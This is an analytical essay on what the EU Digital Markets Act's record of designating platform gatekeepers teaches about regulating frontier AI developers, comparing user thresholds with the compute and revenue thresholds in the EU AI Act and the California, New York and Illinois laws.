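# What the Early Record of Platform Regulation Teaches About Regulating Frontier AI Developers

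## Background: rules set in advance for platforms and for AI developers

Ex-ante regulation means rules that bind particular firms before anyone has proved that those firms did harm. Under the more familiar method, an authority learns of harmful conduct, investigates, proves its case and then imposes a penalty. Telecoms, banking and energy have long had ex-ante rules. The European Union extended the approach to a few very large digital platforms with the 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA). Since 2024 the EU and three American states have adopted laws in a similar style for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

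Both groups of laws use a threshold to determine which firms they cover, impose duties from a fixed date, require firms to report on their own compliance, and let a public authority fine those that fall short. Regulators have applied such rules to platforms since 2023 and to AI developers for little more than a year, so the platform record is the closest thing AI regulators have to a trial run. It is less clear how much they can learn from it, because the DMA aims to keep markets open and fair, while the AI laws aim mainly to prevent severe harm.

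### The Google Shopping case

EU competition law allows a company to dominate a market, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids it to abuse that dominance. The European Commission, the EU's executive body and main competition authority, must prove the abuse. Its case against Google over price comparison showed how hard that could be.

Google entered the price-comparison business in Europe in 2004 and did poorly. From January 2008, beginning in Germany and the United Kingdom, it put its own comparison service at or near the top of its general search results and applied ranking criteria that pushed competing services down. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on the eventual decision, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. The first result on page two draws about 1% of clicks. Traffic to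 certain rival sites dropped suddenly by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom.

Foundem, a British comparison site, was among some two dozen complainants. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 November 2010 and noted that no legal deadline applies to such inquiries (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2010). From March 2013 the Commission and Google negotiated commitments by Google that would have closed the case without a finding against it. Those talks failed in September 2014, according to the legal commentary *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*. The Commission brought formal charges in 2015 and 2016, and on 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to stop. By then, officials had gathered 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries and sent questionnaires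 to several hundred companies.

Google appealed. In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the fine but annulled the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search, because the Commission had not proved even potential effects in that market. Google lost its final appeal on 10 September 2024, more than sixteen years after the conduct began.

Even then, the Commission's victory was narrow. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), the judges held that a dominant company does not necessarily break the law by favouring its own products. Google had broken it because of the characteristics of this market and the circumstances of this case. To bring a similar case over flights or hotels, the Commission would have had to analyse each market afresh.

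Scott Morton and van den Boom (2025), in *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?*, conclude that the EU's remedies against Google failed to restore competition, in part because EU law leaves the Commission little room to design strong ones. Scott Morton, a Yale economist, is a paid expert for British advertisers who are suing Google, so this conclusion calls for some caution.

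The EU's own auditors had reached a similar conclusion while the case was still in the courts. In *European Commission needs to scale up antitrust and merger control* (2020), the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission generally used its powers well but had not yet met the new challenges of digital markets. The auditors also observed, as quoted in Sharecast's *EU fails to control Big Tech, claims auditor*, that the Commission had no tool for intervening before a competition problem arose.

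When legislators agreed on the DMA in March 2022, Competition Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's department was on its fourth Google case and had others against Amazon, Apple and Facebook. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager for the political agreement*, she concluded that cases can correct and punish single abuses, but that systematic misbehaviour also needs regulation.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts the same reasoning into legal form. It describes competition enforcement as happening after the fact and requiring an extensive, case-by-case investigation of often very complex facts. The new law has a different aim, which applies regardless of the actual, potential or presumed effects of a firm's conduct on competition. Under the DMA, the Commission therefore does not have to prove those effects, which was the work behind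 those 5.2 terabytes. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper, a company that the Commission has placed under the DMA, from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others.

The change saved time, though less than its supporters had hoped. The Commission opened an investigation of Google under the new ban in March 2024 and ruled against the company 28 months later, in July 2026. Google Shopping took about 79 months from opening to fine. But the DMA provides for such a decision within 12 months, as Kirkwood (2026) points out in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*.

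Some critics defend the slow pace of case-by-case enforcement, which Vestager had compared to a game of whack-a-mole. *Caution on Competition Law*, a short reply from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, argues that a deliberate pace is justified because the platforms' business models and the consequences of their behaviour are complex. This objection to rules set in advance has some force. A flat ban on self-preferencing also catches conduct that would have passed the Court of Justice's test, and the Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Google Shopping (C 48/22 P)* predicts that this divergence will complicate compliance. Rules set in advance are faster to enforce but somewhat less accurate. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the forbidden conduct is harmful and how much damage accumulates while an authority gathers proof.

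### The Digital Markets Act and its counterparts

The DMA came into force on 1 November 2022 and began to apply on 2 May 2023. On 5 September 2023 the Commission made its first designations, the formal decisions that bring a firm and particular services under the special rules. A gatekeeper has six months from designation to comply, so the obligations became binding in March 2024.

By April 2026, when the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) appeared, there were seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. The rules applied to 23 of their core platform services, the types of service that the DMA can cover, including Google Search, Apple's App Store, WhatsApp and Windows. Cloud computing is also one of these types, but no cloud service was on the list. In June 2026 the Commission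 took the view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be added, as EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reported.

A gatekeeper must follow a list of dos and don'ts. For example, it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, let users delete pre-installed apps, and get a person's consent before combining their data across its services. Every year it publishes a compliance report and presents it at a public workshop. The Commission can order changes and fine a gatekeeper a share of its worldwide turnover, but it works mostly through regulatory dialogue, which means continuing talks between officials, the gatekeeper and the firms that depend on it.

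The Commission concluded in its review that case-by-case enforcement would have taken significantly longer to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. The Commission proposed the law and enforces it, and it based this judgement on two years of evidence.

Germany acted before the EU. Since January 2021, section 19a of its competition act has let the Federal Cartel Office designate companies of paramount significance across markets and then, by decision, prohibit each from certain practices. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity and write conduct requirements for that firm. Japan's smartphone act of 2024 is narrower, covering mobile operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from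 the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the Japanese act as a sign that such rules will spread.

Competition law still applies alongside all of these rules. Guersent (2023), then the Commission's most senior competition official, described competition enforcement and rules set in advance as a dual strategy whose parts differ in timing. He expected that competition enforcement would still be needed even if gatekeepers complied well with the new rules.

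### The laws for frontier developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, which it sorts into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives social scoring as an example of a banned practice and CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk one. A separate chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Every provider of such a model has some documentation duties. Heavier duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that the law defines mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Office, a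 part of the Commission, supervises them, and the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches specified levels of capability. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

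New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same core requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for the reports. The trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for the developers it covers.

Illinois's SB 315 dates from July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires an independent auditor to examine each large frontier developer every year. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

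| Part of the law | Digital Markets Act | Frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that the Commission designates, service by service, mostly because they exceed size thresholds | Developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute; California and New York add a revenue threshold for the main duties |
| Duties | One list of dos and don'ts for all gatekeepers | Testing for severe risks and reducing them, largely under a framework that the developer writes |
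| Reporting | Yearly public compliance reports and workshops | Incident reports to the authorities; public frameworks in the states; yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Enforcement | The Commission, with orders and fines that scale with worldwide turnover | In the EU, the Commission through its AI Office, with fines that scale with turnover; in California and New York, the state attorney general, with fines up to a fixed sum |

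Some companies come under both columns. Alphabet is a gatekeeper and, through Google DeepMind, also a frontier developer.

### Differences that a lesson has to survive

The DMA protects fairness between a platform and the businesses that rely on it, and contestability, meaning that a newcomer with a better product has a real chance against the incumbent. SB 53 instead addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

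The difference affects enforcement because businesses harmed by unfair platforms have reason to complain. Foundem knew that its traffic had collapsed and had every reason to pursue the matter for years, and the Commission's regulatory dialogue relies on firms in that position. Catastrophic risk from a model creates no comparable group of injured businesses, at least until an accident happens. The success of a safety law is also harder to measure. Officials can count how many people switch browsers after a rule changes, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety law works, because such years would be common without it.

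The two kinds of harm also differ in how far anyone can undo them. A regulator can order a search page redesigned within 90 days, and injured firms can sue for damages, but these remedies come too late for a business that has already closed. The Commission also found that some of Google's rivals had won back part of their lost traffic but never all of it. Nobody can reverse deaths, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies.

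This makes the argument for acting in advance stronger for AI than it was for platforms. It also makes the DMA's working method riskier to copy. Under that method, a gatekeeper proposes a solution, rivals object and the Commission asks for improvements, over months or years. That is suitable only if the harm done during the talks is tolerable.

Legislators could write the DMA's list of forbidden conduct because authorities had already seen much of it in Google Shopping and similar cases. Developers of frontier models learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and users keep finding abilities after release. A legislator writing an equivalent list for AI would have to guess at many of the entries, which helps explain why the state laws have the developer write the framework.

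The DMA has a milder form of this problem whenever the platforms change. When the Commission ruled against Google in July 2026, it left for further talks how the self-preferencing ban applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. Neither product existed when legislators drafted the rule.

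## How platforms are designated: thresholds and judgement

Article 3 of the DMA gives the Commission two ways to designate a gatekeeper. It can apply numerical thresholds, which is quick, or it can investigate a company's position and make a case from its findings, which takes most of a year or longer. Of the 23 services on the list in April 2026, only Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, was designated through an investigation.

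### The numbers and the presumption

To be designated, a company must meet all three conditions in Article 3(1). Officials and lawyers could argue for years over phrases such as "important gateway", so Article 3(2) sets a numerical threshold for each condition.

| Condition in Article 3(1) | Number in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | Yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three member states |
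| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers | At least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

Business users are those who use a service to offer something to customers, and end users are everyone else who uses it. The threshold of 45 million end users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The test requires enough users of both kinds, so a very popular service with few business users does not meet it.

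Companies assess for themselves whether they reach the thresholds, and one that does must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. Meta and Apple both notified on 3 July 2023, and the Commission adopted its decisions on 5 September. By the time Meta notified, officials had already met the company at least six times and sent it at least seven requests for information, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the judgment in Meta's appeal against its designation.

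Crossing the thresholds creates a rebuttable presumption that the service is covered. To rebut it, the company must submit arguments with its notification that the service, exceptionally, does not meet the conditions of Article 3(1) despite crossing the thresholds. If the arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can reject them without further inquiry. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which should last about five months.

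The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the analysis behind its April review of the DMA, counts 15 requests not to designate a service that met the thresholds. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five. So the thresholds catch a fair number of services that the Commission does not regard as gateways, such as Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com. Both have many users, but email runs on open standards, so a business can write to a Gmail address from any other provider.

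Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service went through the longer procedure. The Commission opened investigations into them on the day it made its first designations, and in February 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four. Bing had passed 45 million users, but a user count does not measure a service's position against its rivals. Bing was far behind Google Search, and a business that customers cannot find on Google gains little from its ranking on Bing.

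### Facebook Marketplace

Marketplace is the part of Facebook where people sell furniture, cars and other goods, often second-hand. It is a good worked example because the company-level test is easy and one of the user tests turned out to be very hard.

Meta's market value was several times the €75 billion threshold, and the Commission found that Marketplace had enough end users. Business users were harder to count, because most professional sellers listed goods through a personal profile and Facebook kept no official record of who was trading for a living. The Commission therefore used a measure similar to one Meta had used internally. It counted as a "power seller" any user in the EU who had created at least 28 listings in at least one month of the year, with at least 80% of them in the same category. According to Meta's figures, more than 100,000 users met that description in each of 2020,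 2021 and 2022, over ten times the threshold of 10,000 business users.

The measure was rough, because someone emptying a relative's house could list 30 pieces of furniture in a month without being a trader. The Commission answered that the margin was wide enough to allow for many such mistakes.

Meanwhile, in January 2023, Meta stopped businesses in France and Germany from listing vehicles and property on the service through their Facebook business pages. On 31 July it capped each user's monthly listings at 20 per category, and at five each for vehicles, car parts and property. A user with 28 listings needs at least 23 in one category to reach 80%, which the cap made impossible. By the Commission's own measure, the number of business users had fallen from more than 100,000 to zero.

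The evidence does not settle whether Meta introduced the cap to escape the DMA. Meta had announced the cap to the Commission in its notification four weeks earlier and published the details on its website. In its decision, the Commission described the 2023 changes as attempts to restrict business use of Marketplace, a description that would equally fit a company that wanted only private sellers there. The General Court made no finding about Meta's motives in its reasoning on Marketplace. The motive matters little for the design of thresholds, because the Commission had counted something that Meta could alter with a product setting.

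The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, for two reasons. It said that it had to consider only data from 2020 to 2022, and that changes made in 2023 therefore did not affect what kind of service Marketplace was. It also said that someone who posts 20 pieces of furniture or five properties a month could still be a business user, depending on the facts. In its decision, it described the caps as limits that Meta was still implementing, although Meta had written on 3 August that they were in force.

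Meta introduced further measures in December 2023 and January 2024. The DMA's obligations applied to Marketplace for more than thirteen months, from 7 March 2024 until 23 April 2025, when the Commission withdrew the designation because Marketplace no longer had 10,000 business users. Meta continued its court case. An annulment would remove the designation from the start and could support a claim for damages, whereas the withdrawal took effect only from its own date.

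On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Marketplace because the Commission had made an error of law in choosing which period to examine. The three-year look-back applies only to the user thresholds. The Commission must judge whether a service falls into one of the DMA's categories on the facts at the date of the decision. It had classified Marketplace as an online intermediation service, a category that requires business users who offer goods to consumers. Its figures ended in 2022, so they could not establish that Marketplace had such users when it was designated in September 2023. The Commission's lawyers conceded the point at the hearing.

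The judges also faulted the Commission's reasoning, calling the passage on the caps vague and hypothetical. The Commission had chosen the power-seller measure, had never contradicted Meta's point that the cap reduced the measure to zero, and had not explained how Marketplace still had business users. Two screenshots of listings from after 31 July did not make up for the missing explanation. In court the Commission offered better arguments, that a seller who respects the cap can still post 240 listings a year in one category and that one listing can cover many items. But neither appeared in the decision, and the judges would not let the Commission add them afterwards.

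The judges did not rule out that Marketplace is a gateway. They accepted that a formal change to a service's terms does not normally take it out of its category, and left the three-year look-back for the thresholds intact. The Commission can designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover, as Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in a blow to the European Commission* (2026) pointed out. A Commission spokesperson called the ruling's effect "limited" because the service had already been off the list for a year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

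That is fair for Marketplace, but the ruling has more weight for later designations. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a law firm's note, describes it as the first successful challenge to a designation. The look-back protects the Commission when a company's user numbers dip just before the decision, but not when the company changes the nature of the service. Officials then have to examine the new facts and explain in writing why they do not matter, even if they have only a few weeks left.

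### Where one service ends and the next begins

Counting a service's users requires first deciding what the service includes. A company with several related products benefits if each counts separately, since each then has fewer users, or if a product counts as a feature of a larger one that is already designated. Meta and Apple each tried one of these approaches.

Meta argued that Messenger was just the chat function of Facebook. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026), the press summary of the June ruling, explains why this argument failed. Messenger has its own apps, people can use it independently of the social network, and Meta promotes tools for businesses to contact Messenger users. The judges also rejected the idea that the Commission should count only Messenger users who are not on Facebook. Meta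 had therefore failed to cast manifest doubt on the presumption, and the Commission had not needed a market investigation before it listed Messenger.

In its notification, Apple treated its app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV as five separate services, of which only the iPhone store reached the thresholds. It similarly presented Safari as separate browsers for separate devices. The Commission treated the app stores as one service and Safari as another. Apple challenged the app store decision in court.

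In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (8 July 2026), the General Court of the European Union agreed with the Commission that Apple's app stores on different devices are a single service. Under the DMA's annex on counting users, two services of the same type are distinct if their users use them for different purposes. Apple submitted evidence that people visit the stores at different frequencies, download different kinds of apps and see different catalogues. The judges accepted that the devices differ but held that the purpose is the same, because on every device users go to the store to get apps and developers go there to distribute them. They also cited the DMA's anti-circumvention rule, which bars companies from splitting up services to stay under the thresholds, as a reason to let the Commission look past a company's own description of its services.

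The Commission had accepted that iOS and iPadOS are separate services, and Apple called this inconsistent with treating its app stores as one service. The judges answered that the DMA defines an operating system by its control over particular hardware, while the definition of an app store mentions no device. That is a reasonable reading of the text. The separation mattered in practice because iPadOS on its own did not reach the threshold of 45 million end users.

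ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation by disputing what the figures showed. It had met the size threshold through its worldwide market value, not its EU turnover, and it argued that this value came mainly from its business in China. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger with no ecosystem like Meta's to keep users from leaving, and that its users also used other social networks. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It reasoned that a high market value together with a large number of EU users reflects the financial means to make money from those users. It also noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and had held its position after Meta and YouTube launched short-video features.

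ByteDance also objected to the standard of proof, and the ruling on that point matters beyond TikTok. The judges agreed that the burden lies on the company and that it is not enough to show the presumption is debatable. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*, a law firm's commentary on the Meta case, says the June 2026 ruling confirms how much evidence a rebuttal requires. ByteDance's appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending in June 2026.

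A strict standard keeps designation under the presumption quick, because the presumption would save the Commission very little time if every plausible argument led to an investigation. But it also means that some companies carry obligations that a full inquiry might have spared them, at least until they can show a substantial change in the facts or the Commission next reviews the list, which it must do at least every three years.

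### When a gatekeeper can challenge its obligations

In addition to seeking a smaller count, Apple argued that Article 6(7), the duty to let other companies' products work with the features of its operating systems, breached its right to property. The designation of iOS had made that duty binding on Apple, so Apple asked the judges to set it aside in the same proceedings.

The General Court refused to examine the argument. Under EU law, a company can challenge a general rule only in a case against a decision that applies it. The designation decision applies Article 3, which determines who is a gatekeeper, and the duties then follow from the DMA itself. Apple therefore has to wait for a decision that applies Article 6(7) to it, such as a finding of non-compliance.

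Apple replied that this would force a company to break a law to test it. The judges answered that a gatekeeper can instead ask the Commission to examine whether its planned measures are good enough. If the Commission decides they are not, it can adopt a specification decision, which sets out how the gatekeeper must meet the duty, without a finding of wrongdoing or a fine. The gatekeeper can then contest both the decision and the rule behind it. No gatekeeper had made such a request by April 2026, according to the Commission's staff document, though the Commission had adopted two specification decisions for Apple on its own initiative.

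The iMessage part of the case failed for a similar reason. The Commission had left iMessage off the list but had still classified it as a messaging service of the kind the DMA covers. Apple feared that the Commission would rely on this classification in a later investigation. The judges held that there was nothing to annul, because a classification without obligations did not change Apple's legal position. They also held that the Commission would have to make a fresh assessment before relying on the classification again.

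Together, these rulings allow a company to contest the count immediately, but to contest a duty only when the Commission applies that duty to it in a decision. A new regime therefore doesn't have to defend every rule before it starts to work, but companies must spend money complying with rules whose validity no court has yet examined.

### Designation by judgement

Article 3(8) allows the Commission to designate a company that does not meet the quantitative thresholds if it shows, through a market investigation, that the company meets the three conditions of Article 3(1). The Commission considers the company's size and user numbers, how far a service gains value as more people join it, advantages of scale and data, how hard it is for customers to leave, and the company's other businesses. The DMA sets a target of 12 months for the investigation.

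They first did this with iPadOS. The investigation opened on 5 September 2023, together with the first designations, and ended in a designation on 29 April 2024. The judgement was an easy one because iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users. It fell only slightly short of 45 million end users, and the Commission expected their number to rise. The Commission also found that Apple used its wider range of products to discourage people from switching to other tablets, and that developers could not reasonably ignore the iPad's customers.

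Cloud computing services were harder to designate. When companies had to notify the European Commission in 2023, none of the big cloud providers did, and they told the Commission that they did not reach the thresholds. According to the Commission's staff document, several respondents to its consultation blamed the definitions of end user and business user. Those definitions suit an app store, where developers and customers both have accounts. A traveller who books a room on a website that runs on Amazon's servers deals with the website and usually doesn't know who owns the servers. The traveller depends on those servers but isn't counted as a monthly active user of Amazon's cloud service.

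In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, describing the two as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It said that their investments seemed to have significantly outpaced those of competitors, and that their customers faced high costs if they wanted to leave. It added that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand within their own systems.

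Amazon objected that applying the DMA to the cloud would regulate away European competitiveness and resilience, as The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) reported. Other critics argued more specifically in the consultation that cloud markets do not tend to tip towards a single winner. This is a serious objection because tipping is one of the main reasons for having the DMA. The Commission's case rests more on lock-in, which can keep customers stuck with the provider they chose first even when a market has several large ones.

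The final decisions came on 8 December 2026. *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives as part of the Commission's reasoning that Amazon and Microsoft had held their leading positions for about 20 years, and that many businesses in travel, health, finance and retail relied on them to provide digital services to consumers. *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, a summary of the announcement by the AI-assisted news site Data Governance Signal, adds that the Commission said proprietary technical features made it difficult to switch.

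The investigations took almost 13 months, slightly over the target. By the time the obligations bind in June 2027, more than four years will have passed since the DMA began to apply. Throughout that time, the two largest providers of cloud computing, a service the legislators had listed by name, will have fallen outside the thresholds. It is also uncertain how well the obligations will fit cloud services. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, was still open when the Commission designated the two services.

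### The British and German tests

The United Kingdom and Germany rely mainly on judgement to designate firms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a firm strategic market status only if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the digital activity concerned and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other firms depend on the activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power. A firm can be designated only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, but exceeding either figure creates no presumption that it should be designated.

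The CMA has nine months to complete an investigation, which it can extend by three, and a designation lasts five years. It opened its first case, on Google's general search services, on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. Its cases on Apple's and Google's mobile platforms ran from 23 January to 22 October. Because the CMA writes its own description of the activity, it could also decide which new products to include. It included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in the search designation and left out the Gemini assistant, subject to review.

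Section 19a of the German competition act contains no numerical threshold. The Federal Cartel Office decides whether a company is of paramount significance by looking at factors such as dominance on one or more markets, financial strength, activities in related markets, access to data and influence over other firms' access to customers. The act sets no deadline for the decision, and a finding expires after five years. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which upheld the findings against Amazon in 2024 and Apple in 2025.

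| Designation | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: first six gatekeepers, by thresholds | July 2023 | September 2023 | 9 weeks |
| EU: iPadOS, by judgement | September 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| EU: AWS and Azure, by judgement | November 2025 | December 2026 | 13 months |
| UK: Google, general search | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| UK: Apple and Google, mobile platforms | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
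| Germany: Google | May 2021 | December 2021 | 7 months |
| Germany: Amazon | May 2021 | July 2022 | 14 months |
| Germany: Meta | January 2021 | May 2022 | 15 months |
| Germany: Microsoft | March 2023 | September 2024 | 18 months |
| Germany: Apple | June 2021 | April 2023 | 21 months |

The table makes the European thresholds look somewhat faster than they are, because it leaves out the months of meetings before the companies notified. It also understates how long the British and German systems take to affect a company's conduct, because those authorities must still impose duties firm by firm after designation, whereas a gatekeeper's duties bind without any further decision. In return, the British and German designations already contain an analysis of the firm's position, and a German court has twice found the German authority's analysis sufficient.

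### Numbers with judgement behind them

The main argument for thresholds is speed. Within nine weeks the Commission had put 22 services of six companies under the rules. No authority that designates companies one at a time has come near that rate. Germany needed more than three and a half years to designate five companies, even though its courts were far from hostile.

A threshold measures a proxy for what legislators care about, and the European record shows several ways the proxy can be a poor measure. The count may include services with little power, such as an email provider. It may miss a powerful service whose customers are not counted as users, as happened with cloud computing. It may also depend on the company's own decisions. The Marketplace cap is the clearest example, even if Meta adopted it for reasons unrelated to EU regulation.

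The DMA uses judgement to correct the first two defects. A company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate below the thresholds. The European Commission's staff document defends this combination, treating rebuttal as the correction for false positives and investigation as the correction for false negatives, and concludes that the thresholds need no change. The Commission is assessing its own work, but the outcomes mostly support its conclusion. It dropped services that few people would call gateways, and it eventually reached AWS and Azure.

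Removing a service that does not belong on the list takes weeks or months, but adding one that does has taken between eight and thirteen months. Where a missed service mainly leads to higher prices and fewer choices, a legislator might accept a year's delay. The same delay would matter much more for the most capable AI models, since a developer may well have replaced the model before the investigation ends. A law that combines thresholds and judgement in the same way for frontier developers needs thresholds that are right more often than the DMA's, or a faster way to act when they are wrong.

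The DMA's one forward-looking provision lets the Commission designate a company early, and impose only some of the obligations, if the company does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. The Commission had not used it by April 2026. Some respondents to the consultation asked instead for a look-back shorter than three years, because services such as AI platforms grow faster than that. The Commission kept the three years. This protects companies from obligations after one exceptional year, but it also means a new service can serve hundreds of millions of Europeans for some time before it meets the quantitative thresholds.

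Judgement works as a backstop only if the authority exercises it thoroughly. The Commission lost the Marketplace case, even though the numbers were ten times the threshold, because it treated the count as a reason not to analyse what had changed. A page of analysis that included the argument about 240 listings a year might have saved the decision.

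## Which AI developers and models are covered

The DMA's thresholds are based on user numbers, because a platform has power over businesses only once their customers are on it. The laws for frontier developers use training compute instead. Developers can estimate this before training starts, so the rules can apply to a model before anyone has used it. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what legislators care about.

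### The European presumption

Like the DMA, the AI Act combines a broad condition with a numerical presumption. A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines by comparison with the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

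A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve the computers for a large training run well in advance, so they can often give notice before the model is finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

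The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, from the law's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria in an annex. *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The benchmark criterion includes how independently a model can act and which tools it can use. In guidance on AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk notes that either factor can be decisive. The law sets no deadline for these designations, whereas the DMA has a target of 12 months.

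Annex XIII of the AI Act takes its threshold of 10,000 business users from the DMA. The Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, and the annex presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Under the DMA, a service below the threshold falls outside the presumption altogether, but in Annex XIII the threshold settles only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still weigh the others. The AI Act also counts registered users rather than active ones, so it would include a company that opened an account and never used it again.

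As with Facebook Marketplace, the number of business users counted depends partly on choices the company makes. A developer that publishes its model's weights for download has no register of business users, however many companies run the model. If a developer sells through a cloud provider, that provider may hold the customer accounts. The Commission will have to rely on the other criteria for such models.

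### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* is a page that lists the law's definitions and invites comments on them. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some duties, but only large ones must write a frontier safety framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

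A firm with $300 million in revenue might train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe and the United States. The model is at six times the EU threshold, so the firm must notify the Commission regardless of its revenue. The model reaches only 60% of the California threshold, so the firm is not a frontier developer there, and its revenue does not matter. Small changes to these facts would change the result in California but not in the EU.

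| Model and firm | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $300 million | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Not covered |
| The same model after a further 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training by the same firm | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| The same again, but the firm has an affiliate with $250 million in revenue | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Large frontier developer, full duties |
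| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, revenue $2 billion | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |

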